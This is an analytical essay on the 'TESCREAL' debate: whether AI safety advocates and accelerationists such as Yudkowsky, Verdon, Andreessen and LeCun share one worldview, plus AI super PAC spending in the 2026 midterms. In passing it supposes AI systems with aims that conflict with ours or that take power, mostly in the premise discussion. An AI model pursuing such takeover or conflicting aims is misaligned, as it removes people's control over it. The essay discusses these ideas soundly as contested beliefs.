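Andreessen is the hardest person in the table to place. In June 2023 he called AI a computer program like any other and the fear that it will kill us a category error. Four months later, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he called intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and AI "our alchemy", because engineers are "literally making sand think". He wrote that we are poised for an "intelligence takeoff" and endorsed accelerationism by name. He also thinks the Earth could support 50 billion people, and far more once we settle other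 planets.

Andreessen lists "patron saints" whose work he recommends, including Verdon, under the name @BasedBeffJezos, and the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land. Spider's Web, a Polish technology site, notes that the list includes Nietzsche and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, but leaves out the public institutions that paid for the early internet, on which Andreessen built his fortune.

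But the take-off in the manifesto differs from the intelligence explosion that safety advocates fear. Andreessen describes an upward spiral in which more clever people join the economy, people work with machines in companies and networks, and AI makes both more capable. People stay at the centre, and he insists that we will always be the masters of technology. He also denies being a utopian. He treats intelligence as something like electricity, which transforms everything but has no aims of its own.

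This makes the manifesto compatible with his June essay. He can think that AI will be enormously powerful and that it is merely a program, as long as he assumes that becoming powerful never makes it independent. He therefore also accepts parts of several premises that LeCun rejects outright. Andreessen was still making the same pitch in May 2026, when Joe Rogan invited him to sell AI to his podcast audience. According to Spider's Web, he stammered for about half a minute, explained that Newton had spent twenty years looking for the secret of alchemy, and then said that AI turns sand into thought. He gave no example of what AI would do for a listener.

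Andreessen's Twitter profile is weaker evidence of his views than the manifesto, which he wrote at length and signed. For a time in 2023, he described himself in the profile as a "TESCREAList" and also used the label "e/acc". He had plainly heard of the theory, but he may have adopted "TESCREAList" as a joke or a provocation, as people often do with their critics' insults, so the label doesn't show whether he wants to upload his mind. The manifesto shows that he admires Verdon's movement and hopes people will settle other planets. It doesn't show that he wants posthumans to replace us, which is the condition Torres later set for membership.

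### Two people who thought they were accelerationists

Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google before he became known as Beff Jezos. He and three other pseudonymous writers introduced e/acc in a newsletter in May 2022, and Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. In the table he is "mixed" on sudden acceleration because the movement's founders predict a "technocapital singularity", in which technology and markets drive each other ever faster. They include AI in this but don't describe a single AI rewriting itself.

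Verdon's near-zero estimate of the risk from AGI may depend partly on what he counts as a disaster. According to Truthdig, he wants to reduce the existential risk "to life itself, as a whole", and he thinks future life may be entirely technological. He and a colleague wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". If machines displaced us and then spread across the galaxy, Yudkowsky would call that the end of everything he values, while Verdon might count it as life continuing in another form. Verdon also calls the stories of AI doom "fictitious", so he evidently disagrees with Yudkowsky about the facts as well.

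Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan of Princeton) still wants AI sooner but no longer calls himself an accelerationist. He spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity, and posts about AI as @8teAPi to nearly 60,000 followers on X. In autumn 2026 he told Shapira that he had kept "e/acc" in his profile for perhaps six months. "I wanted AI to happen faster, and I thought that was what accelerationism was," he said. Then he read Nick Land and others, and found the movement's emphasis on post-humanism "a little bit icky". He also objected to the fascism he saw around the movement.

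This is only one man's story, but it shows that profiles can be a poor guide to beliefs. For those months, anyone counting labels would have put Narayanan in Verdon's camp, which he left when he found out what its members believed about humanity's successors.

Narayanan accepts far more of the safety advocates' technical premises than LeCun does. He thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human, and he expects recursive self-improvement within a year. He must expect it from today's kind of model, since nothing else could be ready in time. But he doesn't think self-improvement will be very powerful, because an AI that designs a better AI still has to wait for somebody to build data centres. He calls the story of runaway growth a "perpetual motion machine". He also sees AI as a "multiplayer game" in which many companies compete and someone has to pay for every data centre.

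The physical bottleneck is a serious argument against a takeover within weeks. The need for paying customers is less of an obstacle, because companies will buy data centres for an AI that earns more than it costs. In Dean Ball's imagined company, the owners give up control because human involvement slows the company down, yet it still has plenty of customers. Competition may keep any one AI from dominating and still leave people without control of the competitors.

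Shapira sums up Narayanan's estimate of doom by 2050 as "literally zero", but in the conversation Narayanan's answers ranged from "probably 0%" to "maybe 5%". He also gave a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by 2050, which would explain the higher number if he only sometimes counts that as doom.

Narayanan told Shapira that he completely rules out the death of all humans, even though he expects far crazier events than the Hugging Face break-in. If he literally means a probability of zero, then under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, no incident could change his mind. Someone who started at 1 in 100,000, by contrast, should move to about 1% after seeing something a thousand times more likely if humanity is doomed than if it is safe.

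### How much do they reject?

Most of these boosters reject particular claims about when superintelligence will come, how it will come and what it will do to us, so it is misleading to say that they reject superintelligence altogether. They agree most about takeover. Four of the seven boosters in the table reject that premise outright, and only Yudkowsky accepts it without qualification.

Even Michael I. Jordan, a sceptic who isn't a booster, doesn't reject the idea altogether. When Cerf said that Jordan had long considered it absurd, Jordan replied, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term."

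Calling superintelligence impossible rather than distant has practical consequences, because a person who thinks it is impossible has no reason ever to prepare for it. Someone who expects it in 40 years, as Ng did, should change his mind if the evidence suggests ten. LeCun, Ng and Huang have all stated their views in ways that allow for such a change.

### Belief and policy

People who agree about superintelligence often want opposite policies, so asking them only about the first few premises isn't enough to learn what they want done about AI.

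| | Wants AI faster, or opposes slowing it | Wants restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Expects superintelligence, perhaps soon | Verdon, Narayanan | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Doubts it, or thinks it is far off | LeCun, Ng, Sacks in 2025 | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |

Andreessen belongs in the left-hand column, but his manifesto puts him somewhere between the two rows. Sacks moved towards the top row in 2026 because he had come to treat superintelligence as real. He stayed in the left-hand column because he still opposed a federal department that would approve models.

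Gebru and Bender, two of the AI industry's fiercest critics, have the same doubts as LeCun and Ng. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied within days that the "powerful digital minds" in its letter were imaginary. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data, and to make companies disclose how they build their systems. LeCun also thought the letter was misguided, but he doesn't want rules for AI itself.

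Their reasons overlap too. Bender has long argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language without its meaning. LeCun argues that such a system never acquires an infant's grasp of the physical world. At Sciences Po in September 2026, he also explained the other side's fears as ideological, much as Gebru does. Alliancy reports that he pointed to the money Anthropic had received from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. He said that the company's warnings were partly a way to present itself as ethical, and he detected "an enormous superiority complex".

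LeCun is building what he hopes will replace language models, while Gebru wants researchers to stop trying to build general systems. They also disagree about whether companies can be trusted and who bears the consequences when products fail, and no forecast about superintelligence would settle either question.

Beliefs about AI risk still have some influence on which policies people support, as Severin Field's survey of researchers suggested. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at about one in four, as Alexander does, is unlikely to campaign for faster AI. A sceptic could support a much wider range of policies, since they may worry about jobs, pollution or surveillance, or about none of these.

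### Leading the Future

Accelerationists who disagree about superintelligence can still fund the same campaign. The clearest example is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with the candidates they support.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its launch announcement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group promised to fight any policy it thought would hold back innovation, let China take the lead in AI or delay AI's benefits. In the announcement, the group wrote about economic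 growth, working people and "AI-powered tools", but never mentioned AGI or superintelligence.

The group's main practical aim is a single national AI law that would override state laws. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, run the group and present rapid development and light regulation as vital for the economy and the race with China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). They modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. One affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a non-profit arm can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026).

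The main rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its largest known source of money is Anthropic.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum | View of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | Andreessen: a program that people own and control |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Greg Brockman: potentially the most impactful technology humanity has created |
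| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million | Its head, Dario Amodei: powerful enough that companies should slow down |

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports the sums, and Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports Brockman's view. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the group, a non-profit, not spend it on elections.

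Brockman co-founded a company whose charter commits it to building AGI. His view of what AI will become is much closer to Amodei's than to that of Andreessen, who compared it to a toaster. Yet he and Andreessen funded the same campaign, while Amodei's company funded the opposing one. Brockman and Andreessen clearly share a financial interest, since Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits by delaying new models.

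The group's public language doesn't reveal what its donors privately hope for. Strategists talk about jobs and China because voters care about them, and a donor who hoped to settle the galaxy would be wise not to mention it in an Ohio congressional race. But the campaign makes sense without such hopes, because an investor who expects only very profitable software has reason enough to give.

The candidates had even less in common. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. One of its main beneficiaries in Congress, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, said AI might cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". Both examples come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report.

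The group's biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful models. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote for acceleration. In the general election, two super PACs with links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

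By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided. Many of the winners were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, after voters had turned against AI and data centres.

### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never arrived. In June 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only when The New York Times published it on 30 September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes these events.

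Staff had pressured OpenAI's president for months. Some saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before his message, the company published a blog post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown staff a preview on 1 June. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future.

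Brockman told staff he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the group had become. He didn't say he had changed his mind about AI or regulation. He had already written in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and in May 2026 he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. His withdrawal is therefore evidence that the donation was causing him problems at work, but little evidence of which premises he accepts. Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, also said in October that he would not give again.

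Losing the money hurt the group less than it might have because it had more in reserve. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after moving $20 million to its two party affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It finished the election with just over $20 million.

Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that by September OpenAI was supporting two bipartisan bills that would require AI companies to undergo independent audits. It was also helping to fund a new organisation that would try to prevent local bans on data centres. The two policies are consistent, since auditors can check a model no matter how quickly its data centre is built. But OpenAI is hard to place in either column of the grid because it supports more oversight of its models while opposing some limits on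 data centre construction.

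## Does the disagreement defeat the claim of one shared worldview?

The disagreement defeats the strongest form of the claim, because LeCun rejects most of what the two camps supposedly share. But the claim that safety advocates and accelerationists have one worldview can mean at least five different things, and boosters who don't expect superintelligence are a problem for only some of those meanings.

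- The universal version: every accelerationist and every safety advocate holds the core premises about superintelligence.
- The typical version: most of the leading figures on both sides hold them.
- The restricted version: the people racing to build AGI hold them, whatever other boosters think.
- The genealogical version: the ideas in the debate descend from transhumanism, whatever anyone believes now.
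- The functional version: both sides serve the AI industry by exaggerating what AI can do, whether or not they believe it.

Torres's essays move between several of these versions. The statement that TESCREAL is the backdrop to "the entire debate" sounds universal, while the statement that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist describes what is typical. The functional version belongs mainly to Bender and Hanna. Proving or refuting one version doesn't settle the others.

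### What remains of the overlap

One clear counterexample would refute the universal version of the claim. We can look for one in the premise table, first comparing the entries for Yudkowsky and Verdon, the pair Torres compares, and then adding LeCun and Sacks.

| Group | Premises that everyone accepts outright | Premises that nobody rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Verdon | 1, 7 | 1 to 7 |
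| The same, with LeCun | 1 | 1, 5, 7 |
| The same, with LeCun and Sacks (2025) | None | 1, 5, 7 |

The middle column counts only outright agreement. The right-hand column also counts mixed answers and silence as potential agreement, which is as generous to Torres as possible. Yudkowsky and Verdon agree outright that machines can surpass us (1) and that a cosmic future is at stake (7), and neither flatly rejects any of the other premises. Adding LeCun eliminates four premises, because he rejects the claims that superhuman machines are near (2), that language models lead to them (3), that a sudden acceleration is coming (4) and that AI could take power (6).

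Even the generous count leaves very few shared premises. It includes premise 7 only because neither LeCun nor Sacks has said anything that settles it, and premise 5, that AI may have aims that conflict with ours, only because their answers are mixed. Premise 5 is also one of the two premises that were supposed to divide the camps. LeCun rejects three of the five premises that Torres describes as common ground.

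LeCun's views are most of the evidence against one shared worldview. If we use Sacks's views from autumn 2026 instead of those from 2025, premise 1 moves back to the middle column and nothing else changes.

A count like this depends on how one divides up the premises. Splitting premise 7 into separate beliefs about space settlement, digital minds and so on would make Yudkowsky and Verdon look closer without any change in what they think. It is therefore worth trying somebody else's list. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, names four assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share:

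- human minds aren't special or unique;
- the future will get very strange very quickly;
- AI is one of the technologies that matter most to where the future goes;
- intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

LeCun accepts the first premise and surely the third. He denies the second, because he expects gradual progress, and he hasn't taken a clear position on the fourth. In 2025, Sacks clearly accepted only that AI is important, which most governments and many of the industry's critics also accept. A worldview has to distinguish the people who hold it from those who don't, and neither "machines could one day surpass us" nor "AI is important" does.

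So the universal version is false, provided that LeCun means what he says.

### Do they mean it?

Some people on the safety side doubt that he does. A commenter on the forum page *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* calls LeCun's and Andreessen's arguments obvious nonsense and predicts that anyone who rebuts them will face a well-funded supply of new ones designed to impress policymakers. The commenter gives no evidence for this and concedes that neither man denies that superintelligence is feasible.

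Andreessen makes much the same accusation in the other direction. In his June 2023 essay, he borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited from the bans because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks AI has Baptists, who sincerely fear it, and bootleggers, executives who would profit if new rules kept competitors out.

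It is a useful distinction, but nearly everyone with a strong public view of AI gains something if that view prevails, including Andreessen.

| | What they stand to gain | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Customers and support for AMI Labs, and freedom to release open models | He criticised language models while his employer was spending heavily on them |
| Andreessen | Higher returns on his firm's AI investments | His views on AI have rarely conflicted with his firm's interests |
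| OpenAI and Anthropic | Rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and a reputation for powerful products | Some of their founders voiced the fear before they had anything to sell |
| Yudkowsky | Donations, influence and book sales | He held his view for years when few people took it seriously |
| Gebru | Grants and a public platform | She lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper critical of language models |

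An interest doesn't show that somebody is lying or wrong. It does mean that a statement is weak evidence of what the speaker believes if they gave up nothing to make it. Better evidence comes from beliefs that people held before they could profit from them, or kept when it would have been easier to drop them.

LeCun does well on this test when it comes to language models. He set out his alternative in 2022, while he still worked for Meta, and kept calling language models a dead end as the company built its AI strategy around them. He then left and founded a company to pursue that alternative. If he secretly expected language models to become superintelligent within a few years, he would be unlikely to commit his next decade to a method they would make obsolete.

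LeCun's denials of danger are harder to assess because they have usually served his interests. Meta released its models openly, which would have been hard to justify if they were about to become dangerous. He still has a stake in open models. According to Alliancy, he wants several countries to build a free, open model together, trained partly on cultural collections such as that of France's national library. He admits the vision is "a bit utopian", but a similar project, Tapestry, already has the support of the governments of India, Japan and Vietnam. When Amodei and others call for limits on open models, LeCun sees an attempt to capture the market in the name of ethics. He may be right, but such limits would also hurt a project he is promoting.

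At the VivaTech conference in Paris, LeCun said that people who expect larger language models to lead to superintelligence are "LLM pilled" and "hypnotized", as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. He argued that the laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying anything else. This is a plausible theory of how an industry could get stuck, though it is also what one would expect to hear from a founder with a different product. But LeCun's argument about intelligence and domination goes back to at least 2019, years before he founded AMI Labs, so the company can't be the reason he believes it.

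Andreessen's sincerity is harder to judge. Fortune (2023) reported that his essay of almost 7,000 words called for much larger and faster development of AI and described fears about it as an "irrational" moral panic. His firm stood to gain from readers accepting nearly every claim in it. He may believe all of it, but there is no statement against his own interests that would help confirm this. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and he needed ethics waivers from the White House to work on AI policy. Neither man is as good a counterexample as LeCun, and both have said things more compatible with superintelligence than LeCun's views are.

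The laboratories that LeCun accuses of seeking regulatory capture deserve the same treatment. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety, according to Religion News Service. The founders held these beliefs before their companies had revenue, but their conduct fits the beliefs less well, since both companies are building what their founders feared. They usually answer that less careful people would otherwise build it first, which may be sincere but also strongly favors their own interests.

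LeCun could therefore be right that Anthropic would profit from regulation but wrong that its fear is insincere, since a company can profit from a policy it believes in. Anyone who ignores LeCun's denials because of his interest in AMI Labs would also have to ignore Amodei's warnings because of his interest in Anthropic, and would then have no evidence about what either side believes. It seems better to take both men at their word, and then their disagreement remains a counterexample to the claim of one shared worldview.

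### Beliefs and the premises of a debate

Torres might retreat to a subtler claim, that the worldview underlies the debate even if some of the people in it don't hold it. Brennan thinks this is the best use of the concept. If you explained American politics to a medieval peasant, Republicans and Democrats would seem to him to agree about a great deal, including that citizens should elect their leaders and may criticise them. You would call this common ground "liberal democracy". Similarly, an outsider who comes across Yudkowsky or Andreessen knowing nothing about transhumanism will miss assumptions that neither of them bothers to state.

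Brennan complains that Torres rarely distinguishes between what people believe and the premises behind their conversations. Torres writes as if everyone who accepts one idea in the bundle accepts them all, but many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists or wanting to settle space.

The distinction supports Torres's claim in some disputes but not in others. Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree about whether to build superintelligence now, but they share the premise that it can be built. LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about the premises themselves, including whether language models lead to human-level intelligence and whether progress could suddenly accelerate. They need the same concepts to have this argument, but that doesn't mean they share a worldview, just as an atheist can argue with a bishop about God without believing that God exists.

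In 2025, Sacks disagreed in the same way with the people he calls doomers. He argued that their story of a rapid take-off was false, so he can't have been assuming it.

Brennan also argues that the cosmic future matters less to safety advocates than Torres suggests. People who worry about AI generally expect the danger within decades and don't consider it a one-in-a-billion chance. Even a 1% chance of extinction is worth preventing for the sake of people now alive, whether or not future digital people count. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between longtermists and Torres is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone in 30 years.

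This is true of many safety advocates, but less so of Yudkowsky, the best known. When asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, he said, as quoted in Truthdig, that enough people should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". The cosmic future does affect his conclusion. Torres has good reason to say that Yudkowsky and Verdon both care about that future, but less reason to extend this to everyone who signs a letter about extinction.

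Brennan isn't a neutral critic. The essay appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and Brennan belongs to the Bay Area community that Torres attacks. Brennan also spends much of the essay criticising Torres's opposition to economic growth and new technology, which has no bearing on whether doomers and accelerationists think alike.

Brennan is also not entirely consistent about Andreessen. The essay presents Andreessen as one of two people whose disagreement depends on expecting the future to become very strange very soon. But Religion News Service reports that in May 2026 Brennan contrasted Andreessen, who expects AI to be about as significant as the internet, with safety advocates, many of whom think AI will be able to kill everyone or build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star to collect its energy. Andreessen's own writing supports both descriptions.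 Brennan also admitted that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are similar to his, and remarked that the thing Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran". So at least in Andreessen's case, one of Torres's sharpest critics concedes some similarity between the two sides.

### How common is the worldview?

The claim that every leading figure shares the worldview is the easiest version to refute, and Torres could drop it without losing much. If most leading figures held the core premises, the thesis would still describe the field, with LeCun as an exception.

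No one has counted how many people in Silicon Valley share the worldview Torres describes. In the later defence of the acronym, Torres imagines a party there with guests based on real people, including thinly disguised versions of Yudkowsky, Verdon, Bostrom and Altman. About seventeen guests explain their hopes for superintelligence, and their visions are strikingly similar. Torres concludes that nearly everyone in the Valley believes the same thing. But Torres chose the guests, and none of them thinks that superintelligence is decades away or says he just wants to sell software to hospitals. One reader guessed that only 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley are transhumanists in Torres's sense, but had no data either.

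The people in the premise table are no better a sample, since most of them are there because they are famous boosters who dismiss the idea of an AI takeover.

A fair count would select people by their role before looking at their opinions. It could cover 100 people: the chief executives and chief scientists of the fifteen companies that train the largest models, the investors behind the thirty biggest AI deals, ten officials responsible for American AI policy and the heads of the thirty best-funded safety organisations. Two readers would compare each person's dated statements with the seven premises, without knowing who made the statements. For premise 7, they could use the beliefs Globaia lists under transhumanism, including that radical human enhancement is feasible and desirable and that humanity should take charge of its own evolution.

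The main difficulty would be people who have never stated a view. Suppose that 35 of the 100 clearly want a posthuman future, 15 clearly don't and 50 have never said. The true share could then be anything from 35% to 85%, and nobody could tell whether "most" was correct without interviewing the silent half.

Torres explains silence about transhumanism by saying that it is so common in Silicon Valley that people don't mention it, just as Torres has never publicly announced that the Earth is round. This is possible, but people who have never thought about posthumans are also silent, and Brennan notes that many people in tech, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. If we should expect believers to be silent, then an explicit denial has to count against belief, because otherwise the theory would fit anything anyone said.

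James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL bundle from the left. Hughes is a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that Gebru and Torres have built a left-wing conspiracy theory by grouping philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. They were still making this case in November 2025, when the politics podcast Bungacast asked them in the episode *Are we living in fast times* what was wrong with the acronym and what the alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would be.

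Calling Gebru and Torres's account a conspiracy theory is too harsh. They cite published manifestos, job histories and public donations, and their account doesn't require anyone to have plotted in secret. Torres also says the two never claimed all TESCREALists hold the same views, only that TESCREALists share more or less the same vision of the future.

The point about incompatible tenets is stronger, as Hughes's own career illustrates. He once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he argued that a democratic state should regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone. Torres describes the core of the bundle as a libertarian version of transhumanism, but Hughes accepts the transhumanism without the libertarian politics. LeCun wants rapid progress in AI and has shown no particular interest in posthumans. If people often hold one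 part of the bundle without the others, an investor's desire for faster AI is weak evidence that he wants to upload his mind.

The typical version may still be true, particularly among founders of AI companies, but until someone does the count, it is a guess about many people based on the statements of a few.

### The people in the race

Gebru and Torres's academic paper makes a narrower claim than Torres's essays. In the abstract reproduced by DAIR, they say the framework they criticise motivates "much of" the goal of building AGI. A claim about the people who pursue that goal needn't cover an investor who wants cheaper software or an official who wants to beat China.

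This version holds up best against the disagreement, because the evidence about founders is good. Truthdig reports that Altman put $180 million into a company trying to prolong human life, and that he once signed up with another that preserves brains in the hope of uploading them. He has also written that "galaxies are indeed at risk". According to Religion News Service, he has suggested that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Both men run or founded leading AI laboratories, and both have said in public roughly what Torres says they believe.

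Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, is an exception even here. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and stay under their control. He is openly hostile to the idea of a new digital species, even though he is trying to build superintelligence. LeCun is also hard to classify. He rejects the term AGI, but AMI Labs exists to develop machines that could one day be as intelligent as people, so by any ordinary description he is competing to build them.

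Excluding these two because they aren't really TESCREALists risks making the claim true by definition. If a TESCREAList is defined as someone who wants a posthuman future, no survey could confirm or refute that all TESCREALists want one. We can avoid this if we choose the group by what its members do, such as training the largest models, and only then ask what they believe. The claim would then be that most leaders of the AGI race want a posthuman future. That claim can be tested and may well be true, and Suleyman would count as evidence against it instead of being excluded.

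Torres's treatment of individuals suggests that the boundary isn't settled. In the June 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres places Andreessen in "the TESCREAL neighborhood" but doesn't include him among the six people then listed as examples of TESCREALists. The later Truthdig essay on e/acc presents him as a leading accelerationist. In a defence of the acronym, Torres adds that Andreessen dropped "TESCREAList" from his profile, probably because he realised it wasn't a compliment.

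LeCun and Sacks appear in neither the founding essay nor the later defence, although both are more influential than several people who do. Gebru did criticise LeCun by name in June 2020, after an image-sharpening program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man's face. LeCun attributed the result to the training data, and Gebru replied that biased data does not explain all the harms of machine learning. She was objecting to his attitude to present harms, and her objection did not depend on a theory about posthumans.

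Sacks may count as a TESCREAList on other grounds, because Torres treats Richard Hanania's term "Tech Right" as a synonym for TESCREAL in the defence, and Sacks is as clear an example of the tech right as anyone. But a few paragraphs earlier, Torres says that nobody counts as a TESCREAList without endorsing a posthuman future, and Sacks has called the prospect of AI as "a new species" his biggest worry. He can't qualify under both rules, and the stricter one excludes much of the tech right.

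### Where the ideas came from

LeCun's current beliefs don't change the origins of the debate, on which Torres has gathered considerable evidence. Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, popularised the term AGI after his former employee Shane Legg suggested it. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which got early money from Peter Thiel. Thiel had helped Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil start the Singularity Summit conference. According to Religion News Service, Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

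Sympathetic writers give a similar account. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that technophiles developed AI safety because they wanted to build highly intelligent machines without the immense risks. It compares them to civil engineers, whom nobody calls "anti-bridge" for making sure bridges don't collapse.

The ancestry of the organisations is therefore fairly clear. The ancestry of the ideas is more mixed, because three of the central premises are older than any organised transhumanist movement:

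- Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage (premise 6);
- Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want (premise 5);
- I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described the intelligence explosion in 1965 (premise 4).

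They all thought of this independently of the Extropian mailing list. Torres could fairly reply that the Extropians and their successors turned scattered remarks into a programme with conferences and donors.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit its story. LeCun belongs to one of those strands. In the late 1980s he built a neural network at Bell Labs that could read handwritten digits, and banks later used systems based on it to process cheques. That kind of engineering contributed at least as much to today's language models as the Singularity Summit did.

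Torres answered that the concept is relatively new, that people use it more and more, and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". The later defence contains a better reply, which challenges Lazar to explain the race to superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies. Torres says this is impossible, and that may be true if the explanation has to be complete. But a complete explanation would also have to mention graphics chips, advertising revenue and rivalry with China. Video game makers created the demand for those chips, and we don't say that everyone in the race shares a worldview with them.

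The claim that these views have common origins is mostly true as history, but shared origins are a poor guide to what people believe now. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, yet modern chemists don't try to turn lead into gold. Finding out what LeCun, Amodei or Sacks thinks about the future still requires looking at what each of them says.

LeCun borrows part of Gebru and Torres's case when he traces Anthropic's fears to effective altruism and its donors. In their account, the ideologies produced both the fear of AGI and the desire to build it. LeCun uses only their explanation of the fear, though their explanation of the desire might apply to him, since he has spent decades trying to build human-level machines. His argument also has the same limit as Torres's, because a warning from an eccentric movement can still be correct. But it would be odd to count him as a member of a movement that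 he attacks from outside, in almost the same terms as its best-known critics.

### Whom the hype serves

The functional version doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but boosters who play down AI fit it badly. At a conclave in India in March 2026, LeCun said that even the most sophisticated language models can't match a cat's intelligence, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). At the India AI Impact Summit, he described AI as a tool to amplify people and said it remained far from human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026). Such statements wouldn't help a company sell language models. Sacks also called AGI overhyped when he was the president's AI czar.

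Bender and Hanna could reply that LeCun plays down his rivals' products and talks up his own. This is partly right, since he promises great things of world models. But he doesn't exaggerate the speed of progress or the danger, and the functional version is mostly about those.

Andreessen poses a different problem. He has stakes in AI companies, yet he wrote thousands of words against talk of extinction and later helped fund Leading the Future. If such talk were good advertising for AI, he ought to have welcomed it, or at least left it alone. He evidently thinks the warnings cost him money. Fear may have helped a few leading laboratories look important in 2023, but by 2026 the warnings were contributing to bills in Congress to restrict AI models.

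A defender could adjust the theory again and argue that companies exaggerate AI when they want investment and play it down when they face regulation. This probably describes some people well, and Sacks's changes of emphasis fit it, whatever he privately believes. But if both kinds of talk serve the industry, the theory no longer predicts what any booster will say. It also doesn't explain why the warnings exist, since companies can profit from warnings without causing them. To show that predictions of doom persist because they help AI companies, Bender and Hanna would need evidence that companies fund or spread the predictions that help them and drop the ones that don't.

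Anthropic's large donation to Public First Action is some evidence of that kind, since the company paid to promote a view of AI risk that might also hurt its competitors. But much of the fear comes from people such as Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the laboratories down, and AI companies gain nothing by promoting a ban on their own product.
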